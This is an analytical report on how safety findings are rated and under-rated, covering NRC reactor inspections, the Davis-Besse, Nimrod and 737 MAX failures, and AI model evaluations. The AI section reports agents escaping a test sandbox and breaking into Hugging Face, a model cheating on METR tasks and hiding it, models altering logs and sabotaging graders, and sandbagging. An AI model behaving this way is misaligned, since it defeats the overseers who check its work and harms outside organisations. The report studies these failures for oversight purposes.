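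One official estimated that 30% to 40% of findings first rated above Green later received a lower rating. Between April 2000 and February 2001, the NRC lowered three of ten such reactor-safety findings to Green. The audit also gives a figure of two of 11 for a slightly longer period, which is hard to reconcile with three of ten. Both samples are very small.

A first estimate that errs high will produce reductions even if the staff are honest and the plant owners say nothing. Some outsiders saw the reductions as weakness, and one described the NRC as negotiating with the owners and losing. The first estimate could also err low, because the simplified analysis left out fires, floods and earthquakes, and fires in particular can add a lot to a reactor's risk.

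Because these reductions come from checking high ratings alone, they don't show how many findings started too low. In the first year, 632 findings started as Green and 26 started higher. If 1% of the 632 should have been White, those six errors would outnumber the two or three findings that the NRC lowered to Green.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Significance Determination Process for Reactor Safety* (2016) found that the screening questions used to separate minor from more-than-minor deficiencies were unclear. One question was whether a deficiency had the potential to lead to a more significant safety concern, and some inspectors could not tell from the guidance which deficiencies did. Another was whether the deficiency adversely affected one of the NRC's broad safety objectives. Inspectors and managers said that one could argue that nearly any deficiency did.

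Some inspectors said they relied on past experience to answer the questions, and that deciding could take so long that it kept them from other inspections. This is good evidence that the criteria left room for inconsistent ratings. But the auditors reported only what staff told them about the questions. They did not report how many deficiencies staff had rated wrongly, or whether those ratings were too high or too low.

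The same audit found a problem with the NRC's checks on its own work. NRC rules required an independent auditor to examine each finding above Green and decide whether its colour was "reasonably justifiable". In its self-assessment for 2015, the NRC reported that all 17 such findings that year had passed. When the Inspector General asked for documentation of these audits, the responsible managers could not produce any. Some staff did not know who had carried out the audits in the past, or whether anyone had carried them out at all.

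The reported 100% pass rate is worthless as evidence until someone can show how the auditor reached it, though the missing paperwork doesn't prove that nobody did the audits or that any of the colours were wrong. Even properly documented audits would not have covered Green findings. The standard was also lenient, since a finding close to a boundary can have two reasonably justifiable colours.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021) was more favourable than the 2016 audit and concluded that staff screened issues in accordance with the guidance. Both audits could be right, because inspectors who follow the guidance can still disagree if a question is so vague that either answer is defensible.

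The 2021 auditors examined all 142 severity-level violations in the NRC's database from January 2017 to September 2020 and found that staff had entered 50 (35%) incorrectly. Most of the errors were clerical, such as a missing identification number or the wrong inspection procedure. Thirteen entries should not have been in the severity-level category, and five had an incorrect significance determination. The 35% is therefore an error rate for record-keeping, not the share of findings that the NRC misrates.

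The sample would also normally have left out any issue that an inspector had wrongly dismissed as minor. A programming flaw in the database made one of its standard reports display some correct entries incorrectly. Researchers who use the database to compare ratings need to check a sample of its entries against the original inspection reports.

### Moving the line between minor and Green

In 2026 the NRC changed the criteria. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), attributes the change to an act of Congress that required the agency to match its inspection effort to safety significance and a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. In February NRC staff proposed cutting routine inspection hours by 38% and treating a deficiency as more-than-minor only if it had an actual impact.

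Under this test, a mistake that causes an unplanned reactor shutdown is more-than-minor, but one that might make a shutdown more likely in future is minor. A mistake affecting safety equipment is generally more-than-minor only if it leaves the equipment inoperable or unavailable, or removes the grounds for presuming that it would work. Suppose a pump must deliver 100 litres a second and engineers calculated that it could deliver 115. If correcting a mistake in their calculation lowers the figure to 105, the mistake is normally minor, because the pump can still deliver enough. If the corrected figure is 95, the mistake is more-than-minor.

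The staff mainly argued that the old criteria depended too much on opinion. The NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* lists several undefined phrases that inspectors had to apply, including "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event". Inspectors can more easily agree on whether a reactor shut down or a pump was inoperable. The 2015 training had helped, but it was held only once, and its effect was fading as new inspectors replaced those who had attended.

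The staff also argued that the Green rating had become too broad to be very informative to the public. It could cover both a harmless error in a calculation about a piece of equipment and a mistake that disabled that equipment. The staff expected the new test to reduce the time inspectors and plant owners spent on problems of very low significance. Plant managers had similarly complained to GAO that low-rated findings used up limited resources.

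The NRC staff conceded that the change had drawbacks. Fewer documented findings could reduce outsiders' confidence in the inspections and make it harder to spot weaknesses that appear in several parts of a plant's work. With fewer inspection hours as well, inspectors might miss hidden faults or notice a plant's decline later. In their evaluation, the staff added that a strict test of actual impact could conceal repeated failures if the owner quickly gets the equipment running again without fixing the cause.

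The staff softened the proposal in response to such concerns. The final version counts all inoperable equipment, rather than only some kinds as in an early version. With headquarters' agreement, inspectors may also record a problem that had no actual impact if it is new, keeps recurring without effective correction, or removes a large part of the safety margin. For other minor problems, they can list and briefly describe the owner's noteworthy corrective-action documents in the inspection report.

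At least one senior official objected to the new screening test. The staff's paper mentions a formal non-concurrence about the test, and the entry for Region III on its sign-off sheet reads "non-concur". The NRC withheld the objection and the response to it, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the objection was. This is unfortunate, because a regional office is well placed to know which problems would disappear from the reports.

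### The Commission's decision and the new manual

The NRC's commissioners approved the new test on 25 March 2026. *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* and *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) both praised the staff's analysis. One of the published votes also warned that "the devil will be in the details" and cited Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair who had urged care in changing reactor oversight.

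The commissioners' decision, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), cut inspections further than the staff had proposed in one respect. The staff had argued that the NRC could still detect a declining safety culture after the cuts, giving as their first reason that engineering specialists would visit every plant each year. The commissioners reduced those visits to one every three years. The staff had also wanted to end a regular team inspection of how plants find and correct their own problems, but the commissioners kept it with a smaller team and a narrower scope. The staff's argument was therefore about a different programme from the one the commissioners approved.

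The staff plan to review the results by December 2028. The commissioners also asked for an assessment of how the change interacts with other new rules and said the staff could adjust inspections again if safety performance declined significantly.

The new manual chapters appeared on 30 April and took effect on 18 May. According to the NRC, the revision changed only the boundary between minor and Green, not how potentially higher-rated findings are evaluated. Three months later, however, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) changed some of the higher criteria. A "substantial potential for overexposure" to radiation and a "compromised ability to assess dose" had each been enough to put a finding above Green, but since August each has only indicated that a deficiency is more-than-minor.

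The NRC's *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087* (2026) records that revisions to the rating process, including changes of this kind, no longer need a vote by the commissioners. Anyone comparing ratings over time will therefore have to follow the manual's revision history as well as the commissioners' decisions.

### Changed criteria and misapplied criteria

A deficiency that the new test correctly rates as minor is not under-classified, because its class fits the criteria in force. Suppose inspectors recorded 400 Green findings in the last year of the old test, and 300 of these had no actual impact. If the plants and the inspectors did the same the following year, the new test would rate those 300 as minor, and the reports would contain only the other 100. Somebody who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the plants had become much safer or that the inspectors had become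 lenient.

Changes to the rating criteria have already reduced the number of higher ratings. The average yearly number of findings above Green was about 70% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. The NRC attributes much of the decline to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous, but some of it to revised thresholds for security findings. It does not say how much of the decline came from the revised thresholds, so the 70% figure overstates the improvement by an unknown amount.

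An auditor would find out whether inspectors misapply the new test by using the new criteria to re-rate deficiencies from after 18 May 2026. To measure the effect of the change, the auditor would rate one set of deficiencies twice, once under the old test and once under the new one. The Green findings from before the change suit this because their files exist. Deficiencies that inspectors have since dismissed as minor will be harder to study. The new lists of noteworthy documents could help, but inspectors choose what goes on them, so they might leave out the problems they underestimated.

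The new criteria would be too lax if deficiencies without actual impact tended to be early signs of serious trouble. The NRC could test this with its 25 years of findings under the colour system, for example by checking whether plants with many such Green findings were more likely to get a White or Yellow one in the following years.

According to the staff's paper, inspections of how plants find and correct their own problems produced 972 findings over ten years, of which only 12 were White. Very few of the problems were serious when inspectors rated them, but the figures don't show whether the others were warnings, because a small problem that later grew into a large one would still have counted as Green.

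### Accident precursors as a second opinion

The NRC's accident-precursor programme provides another record of risk, one that depends less on how inspectors apply the more-than-minor test. It analyses events that brought a plant closer to an accident, such as a loss of outside power or the degradation of safety equipment. The NRC's criteria for calling an event a precursor have stayed fairly constant since 2000, which makes the long-term trend in precursors more trustworthy than the trend in Green findings.

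The yearly number of precursors fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Emergency shutdowns have averaged about half as many per year since 2020 as in the first five years of the colour system, although they rose slightly towards the end. The staff took these trends, along with the 70% fall in findings above Green, as evidence that plants had become safer and needed less inspection. Because all three measures fell, lenient rating is unlikely to explain the whole fall in findings above Green. But the trends are little help in judging how accurate individual colours are, because a regulator that wrongly rated half of its White findings as Green every year would see much the same decline.

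Checking the colours would require matching individual precursors with individual findings, but precursor analyses and colours measure different things. If a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while poor maintenance has left an emergency generator out of action, the precursor analysis covers the combined risk from the storm and the failed generator, while the colour covers only the risk added by the poor maintenance. If the generator's failure had been unforeseeable, there would be no finding and therefore no colour to compare with the precursor.

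An auditor would therefore have to pick out the precursors that resulted from an owner's deficiency and separate the risk due to the deficiency from the rest. If a Green finding's share of the risk was well inside the White range, the finding would be worth reopening. The comparison would be a weaker check if both analyses used the same risk model or assumed the same exposure time, because any mistake in the model or the time would affect both.

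## Accidents in which an earlier finding had been rated too low

The audits of NRC ratings could rarely establish that a particular rating was too low, because nobody knew how serious the problem was. An accident or near miss can show whether a single finding was rated too low. Investigators often find in the files that somebody recorded the fault years earlier and judged it unimportant.

When people say after an accident that a warning was underrated, they can mean several things. The reviewer may have chosen a class that the evidence in the file contradicted. The class may have followed sensibly from an assumption that turned out to be false. If that assumption was reasonable at the time, the finding was not under-classified. Nobody may have rated the problem at all. Or the rating may have been high enough, but people failed to act on it. The records of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio contain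 examples of all four.

### Boric acid at Davis-Besse

The water that cools the Davis-Besse reactor contains boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. Acid leaking through the crack had eaten a cavity through the lid's 6.63 inches of carbon steel, and only a stainless-steel lining about 0.37 inches thick still held in the reactor's water. The event was a near miss because the lining held. According to the NRC, its failure would have caused a loss-of-coolant accident and set off the plant's emergency systems.

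Staff had found acid deposits on the lid at each of the three previous refuelling outages. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* traces how they responded.

| Outage | What staff found | How they dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust or brown deposits at one nozzle; the camera could reach only 50–60% of the lid | An engineer's report treated the deposits as no significant problem and stayed open for nearly three years |
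| 1998 | More deposits, a larger share of them red or brown | Staff blamed old leaks from flanges above the lid |
| 2000 | Red-brown deposits about 1.5 inches thick in places, and some 15 gallons of them on the rim | Staff washed off part of the deposits and restarted the plant |

The low ratings rested on a belief that dry acid crystals on a hot lid would hardly corrode it. In 1993 the industry and the NRC had similarly agreed that a leaking nozzle would leave visible deposits long before the lid was in danger. An industry analysis from that year predicted that corrosion could continue for six years before the lid breached the engineering code's limits. But laboratory tests of leaking nozzles had shown that acid solution could remove about four inches of steel a year. At that rate it would go through the lid in 20 months, and the plant refuelled only every two years. Only a minority of NRC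 staff knew of the tests.

The 1993 rating was perhaps reasonable, given the wrong assumption behind it. The plant's later ratings are harder to defend, because its own files showed they were too low. Red or brown deposits meant that steel was corroding, but in 1998 staff took the colour as a sign that the deposits were old. The flanges had leaked little or not at all over the previous four years, while the deposits kept growing. In April 2000 an engineer noted on a checklist that corrosion was present and recommended a detailed inspection, but nobody completed the checklist.

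Because of the low rating, the plant treated cleaning the lid as routine decontamination instead of safety work, so staff usually did it without detailed instructions. Managers also put off cutting larger access holes at least 11 times, partly because they thought safety did not require them. Without the holes, staff could not properly see the middle of the lid, so the low rating helped hide evidence that might have led to a higher one.

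### Three checks that left the rating alone

The plant's quality auditors reviewed the work done in the 2000 outage. They reported that staff had "adequately classified" boric acid leakage and praised the cleaning of the lid as thorough. They told the NRC task force that they had based their view of the cleaning on the written condition report. They had not inspected the lid, observed the cleaning or watched the videotapes, which showed deposits still in place.

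The NRC's senior resident inspector also knew about the deposits at the time. He did not consider them significant, and he did not inspect them or tell his supervisor. He later recalled white crystals, and not many of them, but one of the plant's two reports on the deposits described red-brown leakage and had photographs attached. He was not sure which of the two he had read.

In 2001 an NRC team examined how well the plant corrected its problems. The plant wrote thousands of reports a year, so the team chose its cases from a list of short summaries. The summary of the most important report mentioned that boric acid had leaked from holes around the lid, but left out its colour, its thickness and the amount, 15 gallons. The team did not select that report. Each of these checks could have raised the rating, but two relied on somebody else's description of the problem, and the third on one inspector's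 quick judgement.

### Problems without a rating, and a rating without a result

The NRC never rated much of the other evidence at Davis-Besse. Between 1998 and 2001, staff cleaned boric acid off the containment's air coolers 28 times. The filters on the radiation monitors clogged so often that staff sometimes replaced them daily, and in 1999 a laboratory found iron oxide in them, probably from a very small steam leak. The NRC task force concluded that inspectors should have recorded related failures by the plant as findings, but none had received even a Green rating.

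Each symptom meant little on its own. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the plant's owner as admitting that staff had recognised all the problems but that "no collective significance was recognised". Reviewers who rate each report separately can give every symptom a defensible low rating and still miss what the symptoms have in common. Better reviewers would not necessarily have solved this, because somebody first had to compare the reports.

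Some problems never reached the plant's files. Engineers told the task force that staff did not always report problems, because whoever reported one often had to solve it as well. The engineering department had shrunk by 44% in ten years. This is direct evidence that extra work discourages reporting, but here the pressure led staff to leave problems unreported rather than to rate them too low.

The NRC did rate one earlier problem seriously. In 1998 acid from a leaking valve had dissolved one of the nuts holding the valve together and 93% of another. The agency issued a Severity Level III violation, one step above its lowest level. The plant responded with a one-hour training session, but some of the people who later dealt with the lid did not attend. Some NRC managers saw the problem as nuts made from the wrong metal rather than acid corrosion, and the agency never checked whether the corrections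 had worked. The task force thought the plant should have used the lessons from the valve to find the damage to the lid by spring 2000.

The NRC team that first investigated the cavity described several missed opportunities but did not assess how much risk the damage had added. The agency eventually rated the leak Red, its most serious colour rating. According to the corporate watchdog Good Jobs First, the NRC proposed penalties of $5.45 million in April 2005, including $5 million for running the reactor with the leak.

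### The Nimrod's unfinished safety case

A Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The British government commissioned a review from the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, much of which concerns the aircraft's safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) explains that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

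The Nimrod's safety case was drawn up between 2001 and 2005, when the aircraft had been flying for 30 years. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". People had grown used to the design and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified".

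Only about 30% of the hazards had therefore been through the whole process. An auditor who checked whether those hazards were classified correctly would have learned nothing about the other 70%, and could have given a good report on a seriously defective safety case. An unclassified hazard is also visibly unfinished work, whereas a low rating suggests that somebody has assessed the hazard and found little to worry about.

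The ministry's project team then rated the hazards that had been left unrated. One was the risk of fire from a duct that carried very hot air close to the aircraft's fuel. The team rated this as tolerable, so the Nimrod could go on flying with the duct in use. Haddon-Cave concluded that the rating was wrong and that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

The team also had a warning before the accident, when a duct of the same type ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's view that this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still in preparation, so the team could have reconsidered the tolerable rating without reopening a finished document.

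### The 737 MAX and the assumptions behind a class

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A new function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) played a central part in both crashes. It moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and both times the sensor reading was wrong.

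Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by its worst effect, on a scale of no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The Indonesian accident investigators found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. Boeing therefore did not have to do two stricter analyses, which are compulsory only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. One works through the ways each component could fail, and the other works backwards from a dangerous event to the faults that could cause it. Either might have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on one sensor at a time.

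The rating depended on how far MCAS could move the tail and how quickly pilots would counter it. How far it could move the tail changed during development. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign authorities to examine what had happened, and they published the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to Bellamy's (2019) summary of the review, MCAS used a table of values that covered high speeds in the version for an earlier aircraft, a military tanker based on the Boeing 767, and Boeing added values for low speeds during the MAX's flight tests. The Indonesian investigators found that the simulator tests behind the hazard rating did not include the largest tail movement that the final version could command.

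The experts also concluded that Boeing had not adequately evaluated the worst that could happen if the sensor failed, including the effects in the cockpit. A faulty sensor set off several warnings at once, so pilots had to identify the MCAS problem among them. If pilots could always recognise and correct an unwanted tail movement within seconds, "major" might well have been the right class. Someone who checked only whether Boeing had applied the definition correctly could have approved the rating, so an auditor needed to test the assumption about the pilots.

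The FAA was poorly placed to correct the rating because it had not been told fully what MCAS did. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the review found that Boeing's description of MCAS lacked full details of when the system activated and how strongly it could push the nose down. As with the short summary at Davis-Besse, the information that would have raised the rating did not reach the people who might have used it.

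### How much of this is hindsight

Warning signs are easier to pick out once investigators know what happened. The NRC task force already knew there was a cavity beside the nozzle when it judged that the growing deposits and the lack of flange leaks "strongly suggested the possibility" of a leaking nozzle. An engineer in 1998 read the same facts among thousands of other reports, most of them about things that turned out not to matter.

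Records made before the discovery are more trustworthy than judgements made after it, and Davis-Besse has unusually good ones. On the videotape from 2000, some of the people inspecting the lid sound astonished and speak of "mountains" of boron. The checklist from April 2000 identified corrosion. In May 2001, ten months before anyone saw the cavity, a Davis-Besse engineer told an industry workshop that staff had failed to recognise red-brown deposits on the valve as a sign of major damage. The last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" So at least some people at the plant knew what the colour meant before the cavity was found.

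Interviews are weaker evidence. One engineer told the task force that plant staff had not known that a red colour indicated corrosion, but the task force thought this was inconsistent with the 1996 report, which he had written. People who have just been through a scandal have reasons to remember knowing less than they did, and may sincerely believe it. Even genuine records can give a misleading picture of how clear the danger was, because investigators choose which ones to quote.

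A fairer test would be to mix the Davis-Besse file from April 2000 with files on deposits at plants that turned out to be undamaged, and have engineers who did not know what had happened rate them all. If most rate the Davis-Besse file high and the others low, the original rating was a mistake that competent people could have avoided. If they rate all the files low, the criteria or the general state of knowledge is more to blame than the staff. If they rate all the files high, they might just be cautious, perhaps because they guessed the purpose of the exercise.

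### Why accidents nearly always follow low ratings

Selection bias is a larger problem in these cases than hindsight. Suppose 50 findings would eventually cause an accident if nobody corrected them. Reviewers rate 45 of them high, and the owner fixes those. They rate the other five low. Every accident that follows will come from one of those five, so investigators will find a low rating every time, even though the reviewers caught 90% of the dangerous findings. Investigators would still find a low rating every time if the reviewers had caught 49 of the 50.

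If the reviewers in this example had also rated 50 of the 950 harmless findings high, they would have over-classified ten times as many findings as they under-classified. But no commission of inquiry examines an unnecessary repair, and nobody counts the 900 harmless findings that the reviewers correctly rated low. Accident reports can therefore make reviewers look lenient whether or not they are. The exception is an accident that follows a high rating, because it points to a failure to act. The leaking valve at Davis-Besse was partly such a case.

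The belief that cracks would not quickly lead to a ruined lid seems to have been correct at nearly every other plant, though the evidence is limited. Inspections in 2001 had found nozzle cracks at every other plant of the same make as Davis-Besse. After the damage at Davis-Besse was discovered, Nuclear Engineering International reported that none of the other plants appeared to be heading for similar damage.

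A low rating may still have been wrong at those plants. When rating a finding too low does much more harm than rating it too high, even a finding with a 10% chance of being significant can deserve a high rating, though most such findings will turn out to be harmless. A good outcome is therefore almost as weak as a bad one as evidence about a single rating.

The three cases establish that serious under-classification happens in organisations with written criteria, internal auditors and a regulator. They also show in detail how a rating that is too low can pass several checks uncorrected. They can't show how common under-classification is, or whether reviewers rate findings too low more often than too high.

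### Re-rating everything in the same class

Investigators could correct much of this by looking beyond the finding that caused the accident. At Davis-Besse, they could have given engineers all the reports that the plant had closed as routine since 1996, along with those it had treated as significant, without revealing the original class or any information that was unavailable when the plant rated them. If two of 400 routine reports had deserved a higher class, the rating of the acid deposits would have been a rare error, but if 80 had, the plant would have had a general problem with rating findings too low. Including the significant reports would have shown whether it also rated problems too high.

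The NRC task force recommended that the agency review a sample of the plant assessments it had made between 1998 and 2000 to see whether they had overlooked safety issues. Managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, but that does not show that anyone carried out the review. Even if someone did, it would have tested the agency's overall view of each plant, not the thousands of ratings made by the plants' own staff.

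It also recommended checking a sample of older NRC safety evaluations to see whether the plants had done what the evaluations assumed. The 1993 judgement on nozzle cracks assumed that owners would repair leaking flanges and clean the lid at every outage, and Davis-Besse had done neither consistently. Such checks would find ratings that were reasonable on paper but relied on a false assumption, which reviewers would miss if they only re-rated the files.

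After the MAX crashes, the FAA appointed a board of independent specialists. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) gives the board's task as evaluating the redesigned MCAS, the one function already known to be dangerous. Boeing came closer to a general re-rating. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that, at the FAA's request, the company had audited whether it had correctly assessed the dangers of other key systems, using new assumptions about how long pilots take to react. The audit raised concerns that two bundles of wiring to the tail might be close enough together to short-circuit. No accident had drawn attention to the wiring, so studying the crashes alone would not have revealed this problem.

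## How findings from AI model evaluations are rated

AI developers also rate what they find in safety tests. Their rating scales are only a few years old, so they have much less experience to learn from than the NRC, which has 25 years of coloured findings. Much of the evidence comes from the US developers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In July 2026 both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

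### What counts as a finding

A test of an AI model can show what the model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. It can also show how the model tends to behave, such as whether it cheats. Something can also go wrong during the test, such as the model getting into a real company's computers.

A single event can involve all of these. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents (AI models set up to use tools and work through many steps alone) escaped their sealed test environment through flaws in a service that supplied them with software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. The break-in was a security incident, and it also revealed the agents' strong hacking skills and tendency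 to cheat.

Investigators also found a problem with the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. A reviewer who recorded only the break-in could have rated it correctly but missed one of its causes.

The right rating also depends on the conditions the model runs in. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the models with the software and instructions of its coding product could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%. A low rating might therefore be right for the product but not for the same model in a research test with fewer safeguards.

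### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a capability High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

| Area | High | Critical |
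|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
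| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model with a High capability. A Critical capability requires safeguards during development as well. The 2025 framework says that development of a model with a Critical capability should halt until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

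Each new model first goes through automated tests. Meeting a preset score suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, which may involve outside experts. It also recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. Most of the people who rate the model therefore work for the company that wants to release it, much like the DOE contractors' staff who review their own employer's restart.

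If the automated scores stay below the preset levels, the group may conclude that the model has neither a High nor a Critical capability and recommend no further action. The group can still ask for more evidence, but a low first result can become final with much less work than a high one. The NRC's Green findings get less scrutiny for the same reason.

OpenAI also used to have "low" and "medium" levels, but dropped them because they did not affect its decisions. That simplifies the work, but the class no longer shows whether a model narrowly missed High or fell far short of it.

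Capability tests can also underestimate what a model can do, a problem with no close parallel in a nuclear plant. They measure only what the testers got out of the model, and someone with better tools or more time might get more. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound. A model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes this, or else by using a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

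Anthropic has comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic also describes some overall risks in terms such as "very low", which readers may take to mean quite different probabilities.

### Incidents and the law

Laws add another set of classes, which determine what a developer must report. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical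 infrastructure. A break-in that exposed some passwords but hurt nobody might meet neither definition, even if it showed that a model had become much more dangerous.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with such rules. The framework sorts capabilities into numbered tiers, and for cyberattacks the second and third tiers closely match High and Critical. But it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. An accident that killed 100 people would be well above that threshold, though it would involve far fewer people than the "thousands" in the company's other framework.

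OpenAI's staff first decide whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and then whether the law requires a report. An event that staff dismiss at the first step may therefore never reach the people who check the reporting rules. The framework mentions the severity rating but does not list the levels.

The rules may not cover some events at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model that carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI used that model only for internal research and did not intend to release it.

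### One model, three time horizons

How testers classify cheating can greatly change a result. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half of the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

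| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven weeks, though both come from the same model and the same answers. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester discards the five tasks it cheated on, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the first method puts the model below the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon.

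None of the methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure ignores the chance that the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for finding the answer rather than for the skill the task was meant to test, although the ability to break into the grading system is worrying in itself. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate has a wide interval. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust.

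The choice did not decide the severity class in this case, because METR relied on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the conclusion was less independent of the developer than one based on METR's own tests would have been.

METR also treated the cheating as a finding about behaviour. It noted that the model sometimes concealed what it had done, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. If a later model showed far less of it, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide the behaviour rather than become safer.

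METR published its post on 26 June, the same day that agents took administrator-level control of OpenAI's software service. OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the models it used internally had partly reassured METR. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research tests. METR may have been right about the uses that OpenAI monitored closely, but the incident began outside those uses.

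### When a program gives the rating

People cannot read millions of test records, so software does much of the rating. When its ratings are used as rewards in training, a mistake can make the model worse, whereas a pump stays the same when an inspector wrongly rates its fault Green. In one of OpenAI's training exercises, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and handed it in. The automated grader rewarded the copy as a success, so the training reinforced the cheating.

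Models may also try to influence the rating. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their actions, insert malicious code into the grading system, or produce output meant to mislead it. None of the observed attempts to change the records affected the final logs that graders and monitors saw. Almost all the attempts targeted automated graders, and there was little sign that models tried to fool human reviewers.

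OpenAI also uses AI models to look for problems in other models' written reasoning. When it reviewed one training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. Counting the messages without rating their severity would have missed this increase.

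This shows why severity ratings are useful, but the trend is only as reliable as the monitor's ratings. OpenAI had also tuned the monitor to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. That makes sense for searching old records, but the results then don't show what the monitor would have caught before the incident. OpenAI's charts also don't show how often people reading the same records would have agreed with the monitor's ratings.

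Agreement between two AI judges would be weaker evidence than agreement between an AI judge and people. If both AI judges come from the same family as the model they are judging, they may share its blind spots or be lenient towards it, and a high kappa would not reveal this.

Under OpenAI's new procedure for acting on these ratings, the most severe alerts summon staff at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that engineers faced before Challenger's last flight. The procedure will probably also stop some harmless experiments, but OpenAI's report does not estimate how many.

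### How OpenAI first judged the warnings

OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe several times when staff noticed part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not realise how significant this was |
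| 27 June | Agents using the software service as a message board and as a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator-level control of the service | Staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the service's credentials | Staff stopped the test and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

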